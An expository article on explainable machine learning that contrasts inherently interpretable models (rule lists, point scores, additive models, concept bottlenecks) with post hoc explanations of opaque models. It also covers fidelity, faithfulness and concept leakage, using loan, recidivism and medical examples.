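# Restricting explanation to interpretable data and procedures, and the case for explaining opaque models

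## What it means to restrict explanation to interpretable systems

Explainable AI is the study of how to make the results of automated systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. It is needed because lenders, courts and hospitals rely on models that nobody can follow. Some researchers would use only models simple enough for a person to follow where the stakes are high. Others would keep the opaque models and explain them, usually with a second, simpler model. The dispute confuses outsiders, partly because it concerns two different rules and partly because its central term, "interpretable", has no agreed meaning.

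### Models, features and networks

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns an input into a prediction. An algorithm derives this function from past examples, each of which pairs an input with the correct output, in a process called training. For a loan model, the examples would be old loans, with what the bank knew about the borrower as the input and whether the borrower repaid as the output. Each fact that enters the model is called a feature. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018), the American credit-scoring company FICO uses features such as the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. To automate the decision, a lender adds a rule, such as refusing everyone whose predicted chance of repaying falls below a cutoff.

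A model can learn the wrong correlation from its training data. Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A model trained on them might label every orange object a basketball and still score well on test pictures from the same set. Test scores alone would not expose this fault, which is one reason people want to see how a model works.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone with the weights and a calculator can redo the sum. A deep neural network combines a vast number of such sums. Each unit in the network takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a signal if the total is high enough. The units are arranged in layers. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, explains that a network counts as deep if it has at least two layers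 between the input layer and the output layer. The training algorithm changes the weights whenever the network gets an example wrong. Some networks already had hundreds of billions of connections when Fleisher wrote.

The developers know how a unit works, how the units connect and which algorithm set the weights. But they often cannot tell what a given unit or layer contributes to the result, or why the model as a whole is reliable.

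### Too complicated, or secret

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company published it.

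The two kinds of opacity call for different remedies. Publishing COMPAS would end its opacity, but publishing every weight of a large neural network would barely help readers understand it. Drawing on earlier work by Burrell, Fleisher adds that a model a statistician can follow may still be opaque to a loan applicant with no technical training. Opacity therefore depends on the audience, so a rule that requires interpretable models has to specify who must be able to understand them.

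### Explaining one refused loan

Suppose a bank's neural network takes in forty features of a loan application and estimates the applicant's chance of repaying at 58 percent. The bank's cutoff is 70 percent, so it refuses the loan. If the applicant asks why, a complete answer would consist of several million multiplications, which would be no use to her.

So the bank runs a second program. It generates a few thousand variants of her application, some with less debt or a higher salary, and records the network's score for each. Then it fits a short linear formula that reproduces those scores as closely as possible. The formula has three terms: late payments, which lowered her score most; debt, which lowered it somewhat; and long employment, which raised it a little. The bank sends her that list. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method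 of this type.

In this example, the network is the target model, meaning the model being explained, and the second program is the explainer. The explainer is also a surrogate, because its formula is a simpler model fitted to imitate the target. The list of scores, one per feature, is a feature attribution. The explanation is post hoc, meaning that it comes after training and does not change the target.

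The explanation the applicant received describes the network, not lending. It shows that her late payments lowered her score, but not whether late payments make people default. Oh and Jin (2026) make this point in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* against scientists who read explanations of a model as findings about nature. Even if a model predicts outcomes perfectly and an explanation describes that model perfectly, it does not follow that the world works the way the model does. Any such claim needs evidence from outside the model, such as an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

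### Two restrictions

The bank's refusal invites two complaints, which call for different restrictions to interpretable systems. One is that the bank should not have used an unreadable network for the decision. The other is that the program that explains the network should itself be readable.

The restriction on the target requires using only interpretable models. Such a model needs no separate explainer because it is its own explanation. Rudin defends this restriction for high-stakes decisions.

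The restriction applies only to the explainer, which must have inputs that people understand and a procedure they can follow. In the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, the explanation must be a readable model, such as a short linear formula or a small decision tree. Its inputs must also mean something to the reader, such as whether a certain word occurs in a text. The classifier being explained can be of any kind, even one whose inputs no human could make sense of.

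*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that anyone who relies on an explanation must also trust its source. Using a second opaque system to explain the first therefore only moves the problem. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe work in which researchers trained a predicting model and an explaining model together. The explaining model often learned to encode the prediction itself in its explanations, which made it part of the black box. Madsen and colleagues prefer a simple explanation algorithm that people can understand.

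One can accept either rule and reject the other. Ribeiro and colleagues require the explainer to be interpretable, but not the model it explains. The opposite combination is rarer but coherent. For example, a hospital could insist on interpretable models for treating patients and still let its engineers study an experimental network with any tool that helps, including another network. One can also reject both rules. Lipton describes a system in which one model learns to choose actions and a second learns, from explanations given by human players, to put the first model's internal state into words. He warns that the resulting sentences may sound plausible without faithfully describing the decisions.

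Keeping the rules separate matters because evidence against one kind of system often isn't evidence against the other. If opaque explainers are unreliable, we need not give up opaque targets, since a readable explainer may do better. Some objections to explaining opaque models apply even to the most readable explainer.

### Matching the output and matching the mechanism

The most important of those objections depends on the difference between fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely an explainer's predictions match those of its target. According to *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018), researchers compute it the same way as accuracy, but with the target's outputs in place of the true answers. A surrogate that matches the bank's network on 90 of 100 applications has a fidelity of 90 percent, even if the network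 was wrong about every one of them.

An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it identifies what the target actually uses in its computation. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) discusses this for simplified replacements of parts of a neural network. He compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms put a list in the same order, so identical results don't prove that the method is the same.

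Rudin shows how a surrogate could mislead a defendant in court. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race, and a black defendant might read that the model predicted his rearrest because of his race. That explanation would be false despite the surrogate's high fidelity. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. The COMPAS formula is secret, and she does not claim to know that it doesn't depend on race, but she argues that a surrogate could not settle the question.

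Authors use "faithful" for both properties. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful if it matches the target's behaviour near one case, while Madsen and colleagues use the word for an explanation that accurately reflects the model's logic.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single decision, like the applicant's list of three factors. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives the example of a chart that plots a model's predictions against one feature across an entire dataset. A successful local explanation does not explain the whole model, because a feature that matters a lot near one case may hardly matter elsewhere.

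### What "interpretable" can mean

Both restrictions depend on the word "interpretable", which Lipton shows has several meanings. In the strictest sense, which he calls simulatability, a person can hold the whole model in mind at once and work through every calculation from input to prediction in reasonable time. (Other authors use the term for a test of whether people who have read an explanation can predict the model's output on new cases.) Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it will reach a unique solution. Some people call a model interpretable merely because it comes with useful post hoc explanations. Lipton remarks that humans are interpretable only in this last sense, since the process by which people decide may be distinct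 from the process by which they explain.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency, but no person can simulate one with several thousand features. A linear model also loses decomposability if its features come from elaborate preprocessing, whereas a deep network usually works on raw inputs, which at least have some meaning. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, and that an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact network. Even a short formula can be misread. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

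A list of approved model types works poorly as a restriction, because "use a linear model" would admit formulas that nobody can read. A workable rule has to limit the model's size, address its inputs and specify the reader. Rudin largely agrees. She offers no all-purpose definition and holds that an interpretable model usually has a form constrained to be useful to someone or to respect what experts know about the field. Where to set the limits is partly an empirical matter, and the evidence was thin for a long time. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues found that authors used tree depth or the number of rules as a stand-in for difficulty, and that none of the work they reviewed had properly measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

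### The positions

Madsen and colleagues divide the field into two paradigms. The intrinsic paradigm makes the explanation part of the model's design. Its adherents believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as opaque ones. The post hoc paradigm produces the model first and the explanation afterwards. Its adherents believe that opaque models can be explained, though doing so may be hard, and that these models will be more widely applicable. The intrinsic paradigm amounts to the restriction on the target. Some adherents of the post hoc paradigm insist on a readable explainer, and others do not.

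Rudin is the leading advocate of restricting explanation to interpretable systems in high-stakes decisions, and she denies that this generally reduces accuracy. Fleisher defends post hoc explanation, arguing that a simplified model can give real understanding of a complicated one, as idealised models do in science. Hatherley and colleagues defend it in medicine for its practical benefits to clinicians, without claiming that it solves the whole problem. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that the post hoc approach rests on a flawed premise, while *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post hoc methods can succeed but are not guaranteed to, because standard training does not prepare a model for them. Madsen and colleagues want to look beyond both the interpretable and post hoc paradigms.

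Madsen and colleagues object to the intrinsic approach because its models are often only partly interpretable. One design, for example, answers a question by composing a short, readable program, but each step of the program is an opaque network. Against the post hoc approach, they cite many methods that looked convincing until someone tested them. They propose three alternatives: build models so that anyone can measure with little computation whether an explanation is faithful, train models so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful, or train models to explain themselves. All three keep the flexible architecture of an opaque model and take explanation into account during training. Madsen and colleagues describe these as "first and foremost, just ideas". They consider the self-explaining model quite dangerous without solid evidence that its explanations are faithful, because it adds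 a second opaque process to the one that needed explaining.

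## Interpretable inputs: features and concepts that people understand

A formula that anyone can compute explains nothing to a reader who doesn't know what its terms stand for. Suppose a lender scores applicants with three terms, counting income and debt in thousands of dollars and age in years:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 1 × debt + 0.2 × age

An applicant who earns $40,000, owes $25,000 and is 35 years old gets 40 + 20 − 25 + 7 = 42 points. The lender requires 50, so it refuses her. She can check the three facts and the sum. She can work out that paying off $8,000 of debt would get her the loan, and she can object that age should not count.

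The same formula could instead take the outputs of units 17, 203 and 388 in the last hidden layer of a neural network. If those outputs were 40, 25 and 35, the score would again be 42 and the arithmetic would be just as easy. But the applicant would learn only that unit 203 lowered her score by 25 points. She could not tell whether 25 is the right value for that unit, whether the unit should count against her, or what she could do about it.

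Many networks end in a linear model. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) splits an ordinary network into a complicated function that produces internal numbers and a linear model that turns those numbers into a prediction. If a procedure that people can follow were enough for interpretability, any such network would count as interpretable because of its last layer.

One response is to name the internal numbers after training. XNNTAB, a system for data in tables, takes an ordinary trained network and adds a second one, called a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the internal numbers as a new list in which only some entries are active at once, in the hope that each entry responds to one thing. A program then collects the training cases that strongly activate each entry and looks for a short rule that describes them. On a census dataset, one entry got the rule "not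 married, aged 22 or under, working at most 32 hours a week", which covers only 38 percent of the cases that strongly activate it. The other rules listed for this dataset cover from 24 to 82 percent, and some entries have no rule but still affect the prediction. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable but concede that the naming is post hoc and not always complete. This concession is serious because the model's formula uses the entries rather than the rules, so anyone who takes a rule for an entry's meaning will misread many cases.

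### Turning raw data into readable inputs

The alternative is to start from inputs that already mean something. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tables, where each feature is meaningful (such as age or the number of past strokes), from raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel, bit or word is not useful on its own. A short formula suits tables but not photographs, because a model that used only five pixels would be no easier to understand.

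People usually have to design even the features in a table. A bank's records contain dated transactions, for example, and someone has to write a rule to turn them into a "number of late payments". Preparing data for an algorithm can also make a clear feature harder to understand. Programmers often split a category such as contract type into several yes/no columns, one per type. The explanation a customer gets may then be that she does not have a one-year contract, when it would be more natural to say that she pays month to month.

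Text and pictures need a bigger change. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, leaves the target model's input as it is but explains the result using a simplified version of that input. For text, this is a list of the words, each marked present or absent. For a picture, it is a set of patches of neighbouring pixels, each visible or hidden. LIME makes its variants by removing words or hiding patches, so its formula can include only the features that the explainer's designer has listed.

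The choice of units can change the explanation even when the prediction being explained stays the same. Suppose a classifier correctly rates "the food was not good" as negative. If the units are single words, the formula gives "not" and "good" separate weights and cannot express that they work together. If "not good" is one unit, the explanation is a single negative phrase.

Patches raise the same problem. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, cite a classifier, studied by Ribeiro and colleagues, that relied on snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves. An explanation that scores patches of the image can expose this fault if some patches contain only snow. If one large patch covers both the animal's legs and the snow around them, a high score could mean that the classifier relied on either. If the patches are very small, each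 may score close to zero, because hiding any one of them leaves plenty of snow visible. Scores for individual patches also can't show that a classifier relied on the overall tint of a photograph.

### Scoring how understandable a feature is

Developers usually decide by intuition which features people will understand. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking people directly. Respondents use a five-point scale to answer eight or nine questions about each feature, covering what it measures and how it relates to the outcome. The average is the feature's understandability score.

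The group tried the scale in a pilot, *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), and then in a larger study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026). Both used the same two public datasets, one describing 7,043 telephone customers, to predict who will leave, and the other containing body measurements of 55,692 people, to predict who smokes. In the larger study each feature got about 30 ratings. An algorithm ranked the features by how much they helped prediction and kept the top nine for the telephone data and the top eight for the medical data. The researchers then selected the five of these with the highest understandability scores and, for comparison, the five most informative features regardless of score. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes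 of many decision trees, on each set of five.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the two classes. For the last column, the researchers trained a forest on all the features, with default settings, to check that their results did not depend on how they split the data.

| Dataset | Five understandable features | Five most informative features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
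| Telephone customers | 75.3% | 75.4% | 73.3% |
| Smoking | 75.5% | 75.4% | 83.1% |

Rossberg and colleagues conclude that choosing understandable features barely lowers accuracy, which is true when the two sets of five features are compared with each other. But on the medical data, both sets are almost eight points less accurate than the forest with all 24 features. That loss comes from the limit of five features, which the researchers imposed to keep explanations short. In the pilot, where 54 people supplied the ratings, choosing understandable features lowered accuracy in three of four comparisons, by at most 1.5 points.

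Using understandable features helped readers a little. On the medical data, the procedure replaced two laboratory values, GTP and serum creatinine, with age and weight. Sixty participants compared pairs of explanations and picked the one they understood better. They chose the version with understandable features 185 times out of 300 for the telephone data and 200 out of 300 for the medical data. Another 59 participants rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, and the differences (1.03 points and 0.08 points) were not statistically significant. Neither test measured whether participants had understood the explanations correctly.

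In the pilot, the worst-rated medical feature was "hearing (left)", and the worst-rated feature in the telephone data was "partner". Rossberg and colleagues suspect that respondents knew the words but not how the dataset coded the values. One of their sample explanations cites a customer's "tenure of 6487.79" without a unit. An everyday name is evidently not enough to make a feature understandable if people can't interpret its value.

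### Concept bottlenecks

Nobody can write a rule to count bone spurs in an x-ray, as a bank can for late payments, but a network can learn to detect them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models that must express what they detect in terms people use. One task was to grade knee arthritis from 36,369 x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

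The first part of the model takes in the pixels and outputs one number per concept, and the second takes in only those numbers and outputs the grade or the species. Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck by resizing one layer to have exactly one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

Training therefore needs examples with three components: the picture, the correct concepts and the correct label. It minimises two losses, a loss being a number that grows with the model's errors. The concept loss compares the predicted concepts with the true ones, and the label loss compares the predicted label with the true one. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

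- In independent training, the first part learns concepts from pictures, while the second learns labels from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, the first part learns concepts as before, and the second then learns labels from the first part's predictions, errors included.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising label loss + λ × concept loss, where the developer picks λ. A small λ favours correct labels over correct concepts.

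The joint model graded x-rays slightly better than a standard network. On birds, its error rate was 19.9 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the standard network and about 24 percent for the other two schemes.

In return, users get a model they can check and correct. Unlike a standard network, the model has a separate number for the bone spur, so a radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image can change that number and have the model recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that accuracy improved substantially.

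### Leakage

All of this assumes that the bone-spur score reflects only bone spurs, but a concept score can also carry information that its name does not cover, which researchers call leakage. The bone-spur score is a number such as 0.83, and the second part of the model can use every decimal.

To test whether a model's concept values carry extra information about the knee's grade, Margeloiu and colleagues trained x-ray models with a single concept each. A model whose only information about the knee is one concept should do no better than a model given the radiologists' true value for that concept. The ten jointly trained models did much better, with typical errors in the grade of 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for models given the true values. The single number must therefore have carried information about the grade itself. Independently trained models had errors similar to those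 of the true-value models.

Concept scores can leak information about the final answer even without joint training, which rewards the first part of a model for encoding that answer in the scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data, so the right answer to both questions was always no. They then trained a second network to tell from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concepts were useless for this, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time. A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it also reveals roughly where the image lies among all the others.

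The effect is larger when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three unrelated concepts, but the model had labels and units for only two. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875 (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third concept in the scores for the other two. Neither adding a spare unit for the missing concept nor training the scores to be uncorrelated reliably helped.

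A concept bottleneck is meant to let people understand and correct a model's predictions, and leakage undermines both. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for spread, so it may encode signs of it in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who reads the score as tumour grade alone then misunderstands the recommendation. If she corrects the score, she erases the information about spread and changes the recommendation for no medical reason.

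### Measuring leakage and reducing it

Concept accuracy does not reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that predicted every concept correctly and performed equally well on the task. When they replaced the predicted scores with the true concepts, one model lost no performance, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of what the true concepts allow.

Their own measure uses mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true value c and predicted score ĉ, and a label y whose total uncertainty is H(y), the concepts-task leakage is

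CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)).

CTL is zero if the score carries no more information about the label than the true concept does. A companion measure does the same for pairs of concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost when true concepts replace the scores was between 0.49 and 0.84, so CTL is informative but far from perfect.

CTL can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports it for four designs. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, had the least measured leakage, at 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

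*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more reliable test. It retrains each model after shuffling the concept labels among the pictures, so the labels no longer describe the pictures they are attached to. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which is 10 percent accuracy on a dataset with ten classes. The paper's proposed design showed no sign of leakage. A popular design that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly, because its second part gets class information from continuous scores.

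The obvious remedy for leakage is to round every concept score to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues hold that models with rounded concepts and independent training cannot leak, and their leakage measures stay near zero for such models. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) argues that yes/no concepts still leak, but less. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no questions together captured a surprising amount of information about an image. These findings can all be true, because Parisini and colleagues look at concepts singly or in pairs and would miss information spread over many answers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an ad hoc fix and sets the more general goal that a score should contain all the information about its concept and nothing else. The usual concept loss enforces the inclusion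 of that information but not the exclusion of everything else.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on several designs and found that models that round concept values to yes or no leaked less information, but often did worse at the task and were harder to train.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that eliminating leakage sacrifices too much accuracy. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage cannot use some of the evidence it needs. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6 percent of the birds. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3 percent, predicted the concepts about as well, and still responded properly when a user corrected them. It was trained with an extra loss term that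 penalises errors made when all the concepts have their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage and adds that for a typical species, more than four of the five largest weights were the same in both models.

That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because five hundred small weights can have a large combined effect. They must have had one here, since accuracy rose by almost 26 points. The experiment does show that leakage doesn't always prevent users from correcting a model. But the applicant from the start of this section would face a formula with 22 readable terms and 500 like unit 203. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage also explains only what its concepts cover.

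### The opaque part in front of the concepts

If a model has a complete list of concepts, no leakage and a simple second part, a reader can follow how it gets from "bone spur: yes" to a grade. (Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for the second part when classifying birds, but a small neural network for x-rays.) The reader still can't see how the model got from the pixels to "bone spur: yes". The first part is a deep network, so the restriction to interpretable systems holds only from the concepts onward.

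There is evidence that this first part often relies on the wrong area of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The maps highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg colour". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that models do not need a part of a bird to be visible to make predictions about it. The bird data encourage this because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attributes, so a network can recognise the species first and infer the attributes from it. The explanation would then be backwards, giving a short bill as the reason for predicting "sparrow" when the network had inferred the short bill from the species.

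Saliency maps are themselves post hoc explanations, and Margeloiu and colleagues admit that the maps may suit these models badly. Alshami and colleagues therefore added a test with synthetic bird images in which one attribute replaces another, and checked whether the concept scores changed to match. Across all their tests, they report that concepts were consistently only weakly linked to the right image regions, even in models with high accuracy.

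Researchers disagree about whether a bottleneck is still worth having. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, where a person can understand the whole calculation, from partially interpretable ones, and usually prefer the former for tabular data. For images they accept neural networks with interpretable steps inside, and they cite the work of Koh and colleagues among designs that gain a lot of interpretability without losing accuracy. On this view, the bottleneck replaces a question no one can answer, why the model gave this grade, with ten that a radiologist can answer by looking at the x-ray. For example, she can see that the network is wrong about a bone spur without knowing how it made that prediction.

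The opposing view is that a concept model is still opaque, because people can't see how the network derives the concepts from the raw input. Parisini and colleagues warn that such a model may give the illusion of being interpretable, and the illusion can do harm, since people may trust a named concept more than an unnamed number. For example, if the network predicts a bone spur because of a mark left by one hospital's scanner, the interpretable part of the model will carry that error into its output, and the explanation will still look sensible.

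The first view is right when a user is able to check the concepts herself and has time to do so, as a radiologist does with the x-ray in front of her. A patient who gets only the list of ten concepts has to take the names on trust.

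## Interpretable procedures: rule lists, point scores and additive models

The reader must be able to understand both the inputs and what the model does with them. Small rule lists, point scores and additive models meet the second requirement because a person can work out the output from the inputs with pen and paper. Finding a good model of this kind takes far more work than using one.

### Rule lists and trees

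A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the model checks in order. The first rule that fits the case decides the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented CORELS, an algorithm that learns such lists. They applied it to the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. It produced this list:

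1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The last line is a default, so the model has three rules. It predicts about as well as COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use. A 30-year-old man with five prior offences is too old for rules 1 and 2 but fits rule 3, so the model predicts that he will be charged again.

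A decision tree also applies a series of tests, but different results can lead to different tests. A rule list is a tree that branches on one side only, and turning each path of a tree into a rule converts the tree into a rule list.

The classic algorithms for building trees, such as CART and C4.5, are greedy. They pick the question that best separates the training cases, then the best question for each resulting group, and never go back to replace a poor early choice. According to Rudin, such methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Rudin and colleagues show a milder case on a standard test dataset, where CART built a tree with 16 endpoints. GOSDT, a newer algorithm that searches for the best tree, built one with nine that was more accurate on new cases.

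To search for the best model, an algorithm needs a definition of "best". CORELS and GOSDT minimise a quantity that penalises size:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

For a rule list, size means the number of rules. The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. If λ = 0.01, each extra rule adds as much to the score as misclassifying 1 percent of the training cases, so a rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. For example, three rules with an error of 34 percent score 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, while four rules with an error of 33.5 percent score 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375, which is worse.

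### How CORELS finds the best list

CORELS starts with a set of candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". The Florida data gave about 122 of them. There are about 1.8 million ordered lists of three conditions and about 25 billion of five, so checking every list soon becomes impossible.

CORELS avoids this by building lists from the top and abandoning most of them early. This works because a later rule can't correct an earlier one. If the opening rules misclassify someone, every list that begins with them makes the same mistake. The errors so far, plus λ for each rule so far, are therefore the lowest score any such list could reach.

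Suppose λ = 0.01 and the best list found so far scores 0.37. If two opening rules already misclassify 36 percent of all training cases, no list that starts with them can score below 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38. CORELS can discard all of these lists, perhaps millions, without evaluating them. Computer scientists call this method branch and bound.

Further theorems rule out more lists. For example, when λ = 0.01, a rule that decides fewer than 1 percent of the cases cannot reduce the error enough to offset the penalty for adding it. If several openings contain the same rules in different orders, CORELS needs to keep only the best order. And if two people have identical features but different outcomes, any model must get one of them wrong, which raises the lowest possible score. This last bound mattered most on the Florida data. With it, the full algorithm took about a minute on average. It found the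 best list within about a second and spent the rest of the time proving that no other list was better. Without the bound, the program ran for more than two hours and used up about 250 gigabytes of memory before the researchers stopped it.

The proof covers only one set of training data, one λ and one set of candidate conditions. When Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS on ten overlapping portions of the Florida data, about seven of the lists had three rules and the others added a fourth, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would get opposite predictions from the two kinds of list, although each list is provably the best for its own portion of the data.

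### Point scores

A point score gives each feature a small whole number and adds up the numbers that apply. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep:

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

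A patient with more than 1 point screens positive and should have a diagnostic test. For example, a hypothetical 64-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 gets 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4 points, so she screens positive. Her doctor can see that without hypertension she would have 0 points and screen negative.

Many point scores come with a table that converts the total into a probability. CHADS₂, which doctors use to assess the risk of stroke, runs from 0 points (a risk of 1.9 percent) to 6 points (18.2 percent). A panel of experts chose its points. Some developers instead fit an ordinary linear model to data and round its weights, which can ruin the model. If two weights are 5.3 and 6.1 and dozens of others lie between 0.05 and 0.31, rounding turns the two large weights into 5 and 6 and all the others into 0, even though the small weights may have mattered a lot together.

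RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016) describe in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, looks for the best whole numbers directly. A person's total s is a constant plus the points that apply, and the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A total of −2 therefore means a risk of 12 percent, 0 means 50 percent and 2 means 88 percent. RiskSLIM chooses the points that minimise

average of log(1 + e^(−y × s)) over the training cases + λ × number of features used

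where y is 1 for people who had the outcome and −1 for people who did not. In the version that Rudin gives, each feature's points must be a whole number from −10 to 10. The logarithm is close to zero when the model gives a high risk to someone who had the outcome, and it grows when the model is confidently wrong. As in CORELS, λ is the price of making the model larger.

This problem would be easy if fractions were allowed and using a feature carried no penalty. The average loss is shaped like a smooth bowl, so an algorithm could keep moving downhill until it reached the bottom. Requiring whole numbers leaves only separate points in the bowl, and the lowest of them need not be the one nearest the bottom. With 20 features there are 21²⁰ combinations, more than 10²⁶.

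RiskSLIM approximates the bowl-shaped loss from below with flat surfaces, called cutting planes, which take much less computation to evaluate than the loss on every training case. The planes also give a lowest possible score for any group of combinations, so RiskSLIM can discard whole groups as CORELS does. RiskSLIM refines the approximation when the search reaches a whole-number solution. When the lowest possible score meets the best score found, RiskSLIM has proved that its solution is the best. Ustun and Rudin point out that the proof is useful even when the model turns out badly, because the developer then knows that the fault lies in overly strict requirements and not in the algorithm.

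### Additive models

Point scores turn a measurement such as age into a few steps. An additive model can give it a whole curve:

y = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b₀ is a constant, x₁ to xₙ are the features and each f is a curve that converts one feature into a contribution. If every curve is a straight line, the model is linear. To predict a yes/no outcome, the model converts the sum into a probability using the same formula as RiskSLIM.

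Suppose a model for diabetes has a constant of −2. For one patient, the age curve gives 0.7, the blood glucose curve gives 1.1 and the weight curve gives −0.2. Added to the constant, these give −0.4, which means a risk of 40 percent. A doctor can see from the glucose curve where the risk begins to climb and whether it levels off, which a single weight could not show.

Explainable boosting machines are additive models that build each feature's curve from many small decision trees. Training begins with flat curves. The algorithm takes one feature, such as age, and uses it alone to fit a small tree to the remaining errors. If the model has underestimated the risk of patients over 70, the tree will split at about that age, and the algorithm will raise that part of the age curve a little. It then does the same for glucose, weight and the other features, and repeats the cycle many times. Because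 each tree uses only one feature, the algorithm can add up all the trees for age at the end and print them as one curve, so a reader never has to look at the thousands of trees behind it.

A sum of separate curves cannot express how one feature changes the effect of another, for example that high blood pressure is more dangerous at 75 than at 40. Models can capture this by adding a pairwise term, which depends on two features and is shown as a heatmap, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution.

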